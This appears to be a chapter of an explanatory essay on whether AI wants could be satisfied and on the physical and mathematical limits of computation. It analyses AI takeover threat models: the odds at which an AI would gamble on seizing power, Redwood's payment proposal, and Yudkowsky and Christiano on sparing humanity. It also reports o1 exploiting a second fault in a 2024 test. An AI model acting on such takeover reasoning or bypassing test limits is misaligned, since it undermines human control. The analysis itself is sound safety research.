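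Human wants as a whole do not seem to satiate, at least at the incomes that researchers have studied. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt in daily life. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and just as steeply for high earners as for low earners, so the step from $50,000 to $100,000 a year went with the same gain as the step from $100,000 to $200,000. Each extra dollar went with a smaller gain than the one before, but the gains did not stop. A follow-up, *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024), found that wealthy people were happier still. These findings are correlations, and they concern feelings rather than wants, but they give no sign of a point at which people have enough.

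The desire for status or security can be impossible to satisfy for good because it depends on what others have. If two neighbours each want the bigger house, no amount of building will satisfy both. A country that wants to be safe from a rival may need a larger army every time the rival enlarges its own. An AI might not care about status, but it could want security as a means to its other goals, and rivals could keep it from ever having enough.

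### A gamble for a billion

Economists describe wants with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. An agent that follows one chooses the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose two AIs each safely hold 1 unit of resources. Each can gamble it, ending up with a billion units with probability *p* and nothing otherwise.

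The first AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so *u*(*x*) = *x*. Its present holding is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 1,000,000,000 × *p*, so it gambles whenever *p* is above one in a billion.

For the second AI, *u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). This score rises with every extra unit but never reaches 1, so it is bounded. One unit is worth 0.5 and a billion units are worth 0.999999999, so the AI gambles only if *p* is above about one half.

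If the gamble is an attempt to seize power, the first AI is dangerous even when it is weak, because it would accept almost any chance of success. The second AI's caution depends on what it already has. With 99 units, it would need a 99% chance of success, so it is dangerous only when it is almost sure to win. With a hundredth of a unit, it would need only about a 1% chance, so a bounded AI with very little is nearly as reckless as an unbounded one.

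If value rises with the logarithm of resources, as well-being did with income in Killingsworth's data, each unit adds less than the last, but the total still grows without limit. An AI that valued resources this way would never risk losing everything, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But if losing left it with a thousandth of a unit, it would take the gamble at any chance of winning above 25%.

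*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, bases a practical proposal on similar reasoning. Developers can satisfy some unwanted AI preferences with few resources. For example, they could give an AI that cares about its score on each task a high score unless it is caught undermining human control, plus a small bonus for good work. The essay compares this to how stable societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone will steal if they have no other way to eat, so these societies try to give people an honest way to get food. On this view, the agents in the July incident might have had less reason to attack anyone if their scores had been safe.

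Suppose developers promise an AI 99% of what a successful takeover would give it in return for honest work, and the AI is 90% confident that they will keep the promise. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should cooperate unless its chance of succeeding is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. Redwood accepts in its essay that the offer would not restrain a vastly superhuman AI, which could be more than 89% sure of success.

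The proposal can also backfire. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the AI free to concentrate on power. Developers also have to find out what an AI wants, which may be difficult. When the essay's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task.

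### A modest goal can have an endless price

Even an AI with a modest goal might want endless resources to make success more certain. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still spend energy checking that the car is red and building defences to stop anyone from repainting it. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it might prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

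An AI might have a utility function that is 1 if a certain car is red and 0 if it isn't. Its expected utility is then the probability that the car is red. If more resources always raise that probability a little, the AI always has a use for them, even though its goal is small and its utility is bounded.

The objection is correct, but the bound still matters because an AI that is already 99.9% sure of success can raise its chances by at most 0.1 percentage points by taking over the world. If the attempt carries a 1% risk that angry people destroy the car, the AI should not try. Like the comfortable AI in the gamble, it becomes dangerous when it is strong enough to grab resources at almost no risk. A designer could also penalize the AI 0.001 points for each unit of resources, so that it should stop once another unit raises the probability of success by less than that.

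Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would last. He points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI content with "good enough" might build a second AI that never stops, since that would also be good enough, just as a lazy person might employ tireless servants. The goal therefore permits a tireless successor, though the AI might choose another acceptable plan instead. A goal that permits one is still a poor safeguard, so the penalty for using resources would also have to cover anything a successor used.

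Yudkowsky's more practical argument is about companies. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Developers want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1, in which the model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden text. The practice computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the practice computer, and had the copy print the text.

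This is good evidence that training produces persistence, which is different from insatiability. The model went to great lengths to get one text, but its task was complete once it had the text. The argument about companies is stronger because it doesn't require every AI to be insatiable. If developers build many superintelligences and only one of them always has a use for more, the others' restraint may not help much unless they stop it.

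### Rewarding a return to balance

Homeostasis suggests a different way to limit a goal, because a body can have too much of a good thing as well as too little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula for reward. They define an animal's drive *D* as the distance between its internal state *H* and its set point:

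*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the current level of one quantity, such as body temperature or blood sugar, and *s*ᵢ is its set point. The sum runs over all the quantities that the body regulates, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows. If eating or drinking something changes the state by *K*, the reward is the fall in the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

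If water is the only quantity, with a set point of 10 and *n* = *m* = 1, an animal at level 6 that drinks 3 units gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Drinking 3 more takes it from 9 to 12, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1, a punishment. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so water is worth more to a thirstier animal. For an animal at level 6, the first unit is worth 16 − 9 = 7, while the fourth, which brings the animal to its set point, is worth only 1.

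Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward over time also minimises its deviations from the set point, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discounting, the rewards on any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly died of thirst on the way would score as well as one that stayed comfortable throughout.

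Engineers could give an AI a reward of this kind. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the method to a wider class of problems, including some in which only deviations in one direction count. An AI with a set point for electricity would have no use today for a billion times that amount.

An AI with a set point might still want to secure its future supply. The set point limits how much the AI wants to have at one time, but doesn't by itself limit how much it will do to stay there. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a signal. Within about eight days, their temperature hardly fell. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to prepare for the drop. An AI that looked much further ahead could prepare by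 building reserves, power stations and defences.

### Language models with a target to hold

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue limited goals without drifting into unlimited ones. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple 100-step text games and ran each game ten times per model. At every step, the model saw the full history and answered with one or two whole numbers.

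In the easiest game, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. It could add any amount, and the level then changed randomly by −5 to +3. Each unit added earned one point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly did well, and they waited when the level was too high.

With two independent quantities to manage, both models sometimes let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their target of 100 for about forty steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 too high. In another, it began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and so on up to 325 at a time, and finished 10,978 above the target. By then it was losing about 110,000 points per step and gaining at most 325.

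In a third game, the model had ten units to divide between two totals at each step, with diminishing returns on both and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from the eleventh step onwards and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. A hint that balance was needed improved the results but did not prevent such failures. In a fourth game, the models harvested a resource that regrows. Claude took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

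Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble the behaviour of a runaway maximiser and offer several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when the right action is unclear, or they may copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. Copying fits the most dramatic run better, because the numbers rose by five each time, which looks like a continued pattern. A model maximising its points would have stopped adding, and one maximising the amount it added could have requested a million at once.

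The experiments also covered only two small models, which much stronger ones have since replaced, and the paper reports selected runs but not how often each failure occurred. The results are weak evidence that AIs want more and more, but they do show that a model can understand a limited goal, pursue it competently for dozens of steps and then overshoot it enormously. If such a model controlled a real supply of something, the overshoot would do the same damage whether greed or habit had caused it.

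### Air, food and mild weather

People who decide how much pollution to allow need breathable air themselves, even if they can move away from the worst of the smoke. An AI that doesn't need air, food or mild temperatures has no stake of its own in preserving them. Oxygen and moisture, which people need, even harm machines by corroding metal.

An AI could have other reasons to protect these things. Its training may have made it care about people. It may also depend on human workers, who need to breathe. The second reason would disappear once robots could do the work.

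Some writers go further and argue that machines would eventually make Earth unliveable whatever goals their designers gave them. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and running them is easier in the cold. If machines built more machines without human control, the ones whose side effects made their surroundings better for machines would tend to spread, as some plants do by poisoning the soil for their neighbours. This selection pressure is plausible but does not make the outcome inevitable. Human societies have resisted tempting but harmful practices for generations, and machines could in principle police one another more reliably than people do. They could also settle elsewhere in the solar system, though some might stay.

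Today's models may slightly prefer synthetic solutions to biological ones. *Bioalignment* (2026) found this bias when it asked models to judge approaches to problems in materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. Further training on as little as half a million tokens partly reduced the bias in two small models. But a model that favours biological solutions to engineering problems does not necessarily care about living things, and *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) expresses doubt that teaching models how useful biology is to AI would make them better stewards of the planet.

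### Earth's share of the sunlight

A common argument for optimism is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could take what it wanted and leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied to this argument in a 2024 essay. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors surrounding the Sun, and asks how much energy they would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

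Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance between them. Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. The same share of $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it.

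Yudkowsky also does not expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not show that trade is always more profitable than taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many of them that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

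A bounded utility function would reduce what an AI loses by leaving Earth its sunlight, but not to zero. Suppose an AI values energy according to *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is its energy supply in units of humanity's present consumption. The Sun produces about 2 × 10¹³ units, and about 8,500 of them reach Earth. Giving these up would lower the AI's utility by about 2 × 10⁻²³. An AI that did not care about people at all would have no reason to accept even that loss.

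The best reply is that an AI would need to care only very slightly about human survival to spare humanity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this case in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano argued that even tiny preferences about human survival would outweigh so small a gain. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce such a preference. It argues that most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

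Arnault is an awkward example for Yudkowsky because, as readers pointed out, he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. Somebody who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Another reader answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that humanity would be only one of countless causes a superintelligence might choose. But Earth's inhabitants would have a better claim than a random charity, because they already exist and would be asking to keep what they have.

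An AI that cares slightly about humans may still not keep them alive. One reader observed that if machines were taking the planet apart, air and a safe place to live would become expensive, and an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival might not pay for them. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of them rather than leave them as they were. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky still call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

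Both sides agree that the Sun's size would not protect people from an AI with no concern for them. Yudkowsky notes that keeping all human bodies running, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could provide this even in a much smaller solar system. Christiano argues that the larger the supply, the less the AI has to care. He is right that keeping people alive would take very little of the supply. But nobody has yet built such an AI, so it is not known whether training would produce concern for people as they are, or whether that concern would survive as the AI grew more powerful. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

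### Industry that overheats the planet

Earth could become unliveable even without a sphere around the Sun. Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger, and one of them is heat. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use, including the electricity that runs computers, ends up as heat, however cleanly they produce it.

At present this hardly matters. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, divide the world's energy consumption by the planet's surface and get 0.04 watts per square metre. Human greenhouse gases add 2.7. But waste heat grows with energy use, and Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming it would eventually cause from the balance between the energy that Earth's surface receives and the energy it gives off:

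Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

*T*₀ is the starting temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

They consider three levels of warming. A rapid rise of 6 degrees might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12 degrees, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, the planet could start to lose its water to space. Solving the formula for *Q* gives the heat needed for each, and the last two columns show how long energy use would take to grow from today's level to that amount.

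| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | At 2% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 510 | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 1,050 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 4,300 | 420 years | 12 years |

At 2% growth, roughly the average since 1800, people would have centuries to notice and stop. An economy of robots that build more robots might grow much faster. If its energy use started at today's world total and doubled every year, it would pass the limit for people within about ten years, though the oceans would delay some of the warming.

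Such growth would need a source like nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground heat the planet less, because they add only the heat from sunlight that the surface would otherwise have reflected. Even so, covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees, according to the same formula, and would leave no room for crops.

Machines would tolerate much more warming than people. Singapore, which now averages about 27 °C, would average about 39 °C after 12 degrees of warming. In air that hot and humid, sweat can't evaporate fast enough to cool the body, and even healthy people would die outdoors. A chip that normally runs at 70 or 80 °C would need somewhat stronger cooling. Extra heat would make the machines somewhat less efficient, so they would eventually have a reason to limit it, but that limit could be far above what people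 can survive.

An AI that cared even slightly about people could keep Earth liveable by moving its industry into space or growing more slowly. Christiano guessed that this would delay its expansion by something closer to a month than a year, which would matter little to an AI with no rivals. But if several AIs were competing for the same resources, one that waited a month could lose most of its share to the others. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

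## The limits that physics, mathematics and logic set

An AI that always had a use for more resources would still face limits that no amount of money or engineering can remove. Genewein and colleagues sort them into six kinds. Physics limits how fast any machine can calculate and how little energy it can use. Some experiments can't be sped up, because the world runs in real time. Some logically possible arrangements of matter would need more space or energy than anyone could have, and even the feasible ones take time and materials to build. Imperfect measurements limit prediction and control. The last two kinds are mathematical. Some problems take too much calculation to solve, and others can't be solved by any general method. Today's machines are far from most of the physical limits, but the mathematical ones already apply to every computer and every person.

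### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that it takes to throw information away. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum is

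*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A colder machine needs less, but refrigeration doesn't get round the limit, because even a perfect refrigerator uses up at least as much energy as the cold saves. Only naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, would help.

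The eight-chip Nvidia server compared with the brain earlier draws up to 14,300 watts and does at most about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the group Forethought, estimates that each operation erases about ten bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which erases eight bits, and the estimate includes a little more for the steps in between. Erasing ten bits takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the server uses about seven million times the minimum. Davidson and colleagues use a slightly better efficiency figure for chips and get three million.

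Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps its intermediate results and later runs the steps backwards to clear them. Engineers have built only small test versions of such reversible computers. Reversible computers save energy only when they run slowly, and they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

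### Speed and storage

In 1962, the mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated the maximum speed at which matter could process information. Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives the energy in a mass *m*, and quantum theory links energy to frequency by *E* = *hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant. Together, the two formulas give a limit of *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.

A computer has to move between clearly distinct states. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that each such change takes at least *h*/(4*E*), where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes a second. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up. The physicist Stephen Jordan pointed out in 2017 that energy alone does not cap the speed of a computation, and that the argument for a cap also needs limits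 on how densely a machine stores information and how fast signals travel.

Jacob Bekenstein had supplied the limit on storage in 1981. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view and the hole grows, by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object could hold unlimited information, total entropy would sometimes fall. To prevent this, a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

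*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is *h*/2π. For one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The largest solid-state drives hold about 10¹⁵.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, combined such limits in 2000 to describe an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it turned all its mass into energy and used all that energy for calculation, it would do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Its contents would be at more than 500 million degrees, in conditions similar to a nuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to build one. The Nvidia server, which weighs about 140 kilograms, does roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per kilogram. The laptop would do about 10³⁶ times as many.

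Energy and heat would constrain a machine long before these limits on speed and storage did. If each operation erased ten bits at Landauer's minimum energy, the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would power about 10⁴⁶ operations a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could perform. The laptop can do more only because nearly all its operations are reversible.

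### How large a mind can be and still think fast

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A processor that runs at two billion cycles a second can therefore send a signal at most 15 centimetres in one cycle, so two chips at opposite ends of a room can't respond to each other within a cycle, however well they are designed.

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if it is to think at a given speed, and the brain gives a rough idea of the scale. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels at 200,000 kilometres a second and covers 300 kilometres in the same time. A machine as wide as a small country could therefore be as closely connected as a brain, if it thought at human speed. If it thought 10,000 times faster, the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated, it would have to fit within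 30 metres. In a mind spread around the Sun, a message would take more than 16 minutes to cross from one side to the other.

Even in Lloyd's laptop, each bit could change about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the box, so the parts would have to work mostly independently. This does no harm for many jobs, and a large machine can get a lot done by splitting up the work. But the larger and faster the machine is, the more steps each part completes before a signal can arrive from the others, and the more the machine has the coordination problems that teams of AI agents already have.

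### Problems whose cost explodes

Better hardware helps little with some problems. One is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through *n* cities. The best algorithms that always find it take roughly 2ⁿ steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. A machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as the largest scientific supercomputers, could handle 84 cities in a year. A machine a million times faster could handle 104, and Lloyd's laptop could handle 193.

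Nobody has proved that the problem has to be this hard. The version that asks whether a route below a given length exists belongs to NP, the family of problems for which checking a proposed solution is quick, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the family of problems that are quick to solve in the same sense. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that the hardest problems in NP have no quick solution, but this is a conjecture.

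AI has recently shown that beliefs about such limits can be wrong. 3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the exponential time hypothesis, this takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a proof that the hypothesis is false, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than *n*, in proportion to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*).

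The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every possibility only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm also brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

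Two similar beliefs were disproved in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the time needed to solve it from *n*² to *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, before any overhead. The other concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the time fell from *n*³ to *n*^2.9995.

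By contrast, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number derived from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and rose to 96% after this proof. A sufficiently clever AI may show that a supposed limit doesn't exist, but it can't remove a real one.

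### Worst cases and exact answers

Some people conclude from complexity theory that superhuman AI can't be much more capable than people. The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*: most tasks that take intelligence are computationally very hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The rewards for solving them are also only slightly larger, and make little difference in the long run.

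Gwern disputes every step, starting with the first. Proofs of hardness usually concern finding an exact answer in the worst case, and people rarely need to solve the worst case or get an exact answer. In practice, programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, although the calculation above put the limit at 84. By 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Shipping problems have regularities that a program can exploit, and a delivery company can ignore a difference of 0.05%.

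An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor eyesight does well if somebody paints lines on the floor.

Small advantages can also matter a lot. Chess on a board of any size provably takes exponential time to play perfectly, but a program can beat human players without perfect play because they don't play perfectly either. Gwern compares the 2016 program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points and, ignoring draws, to win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem to defeat humanity, since "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

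The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument. If designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but an agent facing diminishing returns can look for more. Each AI's successor therefore need not be less intelligent than it is, though this leaves open how fast AI would improve.

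Gwern's point about approximate answers needs qualifying because OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof has a consequence for many problems: finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method provides is as hard as solving an NP problem exactly. For example, suppose we want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. But the theorem only limits guarantees that cover every possible network, so a program may do much better on the networks that people actually have.

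Encryption is a much better example of a complexity barrier, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of a common type would take at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules if each try erased one bit, which is as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 3 × 10²² years. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the method, and nobody has proved that the usual methods have none. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in one family of methods, structured lattices. Gwern adds that attackers often don't need to break the mathematics, since they can steal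 a key or tamper with a computer while it is in the post.

### Questions that no program can settle

Some questions cannot be answered by any program, even with unlimited time and memory. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, *H*, existed, we could use it to write another program, *D*, which reads the text of any program and runs *H* to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. If we give *D* its own text, *H*'s answer about *D* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

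Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. A superintelligence could therefore have no method for determining in every case whether a proposed successor would keep its goals. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the superintelligence needs only one successor that it can check, and it could design successors to be easy to check, as engineers do with some critical software today.

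Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and has proofs that a machine can check, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. One of these is the statement that the axioms are consistent. Adding axioms settles some of these statements but always leaves others. The theorem gives people no clear advantage over machines, since a mathematician who works from stated axioms faces the same limit.

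### Systems that outrun measurement

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so any error in measuring the system's state eventually ruins a forecast. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring twice as precisely then extends the forecast by two days, and measuring a million times more precisely (about twenty doublings) extends it by forty.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. An unnoticed gust can alter a thunderstorm within an hour, and the storm can alter a region's weather within days. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends forecasts by less than the last, and detailed forecasts may be impossible beyond two or three weeks. A superintelligence could get much closer to that limit than people do, but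 it could not predict which days will be rainy next summer.

A superintelligence might not always have to predict an unstable process if it can control it. Gwern cites an idea attributed to John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Ski patrols already do this when they set off avalanches with explosives instead of waiting to see when the snow will slide. Control also has limits, since it takes energy and good information, as Genewein and colleagues note in their table. A superintelligence might steer a company or a crowd that it could not predict in detail, but people who noticed might push back in ways it had not foreseen.

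### Whether the ceiling could be us

In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly argued that there is no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. He wrote that, as far as science knows, no physical quantity, including temperature, speed, space and time, is infinite, so reason is presumably finite too. He asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He also rejected the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but neither is simply smarter or less smart than a person. Kelly expected a great variety of new minds, each strong in some ways, because engineers always have to trade one quality for another.

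His first conclusion is probably right, though the argument for it is loose because nobody knows whether space is finite. The best-known mathematical measure of intelligence has a maximum, so unlimited intelligence is not a coherent idea on that measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, define intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simple ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require settling questions like Turing's. Programs can approximate it better and better, but simple brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain.

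The case for putting the limit at the human level is much weaker. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a body gets from food, and neither requirement has anything to do with the limits of thought. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also as intelligent as anything can be. The recent AI proofs also count against a limit at the human level. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. AI found a proof using a construction that she called "alien craziness".

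Kelly's point about variety still holds. An AI may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at judging people or handling a screwdriver. But it doesn't need to be better at everything to be dangerous, just as people didn't need to outrun cheetahs to take over their habitat.

A finite limit on intelligence would not rule out any of the dangers people fear from superintelligence. Gwern notes that Good never claimed that intelligence would increase forever. The important question is whether the increase stops above the human level. A runaway train does not reach the speed of light, but its operators have still lost control of it. Gwern makes the same point with a fable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, who debate whether a much larger mind is possible. The sceptical worm argues that extra neurons would help little because mazes get exponentially harder with size, but a week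 later human builders flatten the worms' compost heap to make way for houses.

### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues try to estimate the factor by which effective compute could still grow before it reaches the ceiling. They call their note rough and say they are not very confident in its methods or conclusions.

| Source of growth | Room left, in factors of ten | Basis of the estimate |
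|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) | comparison with human learning, plus a guess |
| Chips of the present kind | about 2 | an estimate by the research group Epoch of a 200-fold improvement |
| Any chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 in total | ten erased bits per operation |
| Energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply |
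| Energy captured in space | about 9 more | all the Sun's output |

Better software and chips could together raise effective compute by 19 orders of magnitude. The total would be 24 with energy from Earth and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. Reversible computers might raise it further.

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes 10²⁴ operations, and they assumed in early 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be five factors of ten more efficient. They then add another 4 to 12 factors of ten because people spend little of their time studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithm. Every step involves guesses. Spread over thirty years, 10²⁴ operations is about 10¹⁵ a second, a thousandth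 of the median estimate for the brain that Sandberg cites. Using that median, the first step would yield two factors of ten instead of five.

The chip estimate has a firmer basis because Landauer's limit comes from physics, and only the number of erased bits is a guess. If that guess is off by a factor of ten, the total will be too.

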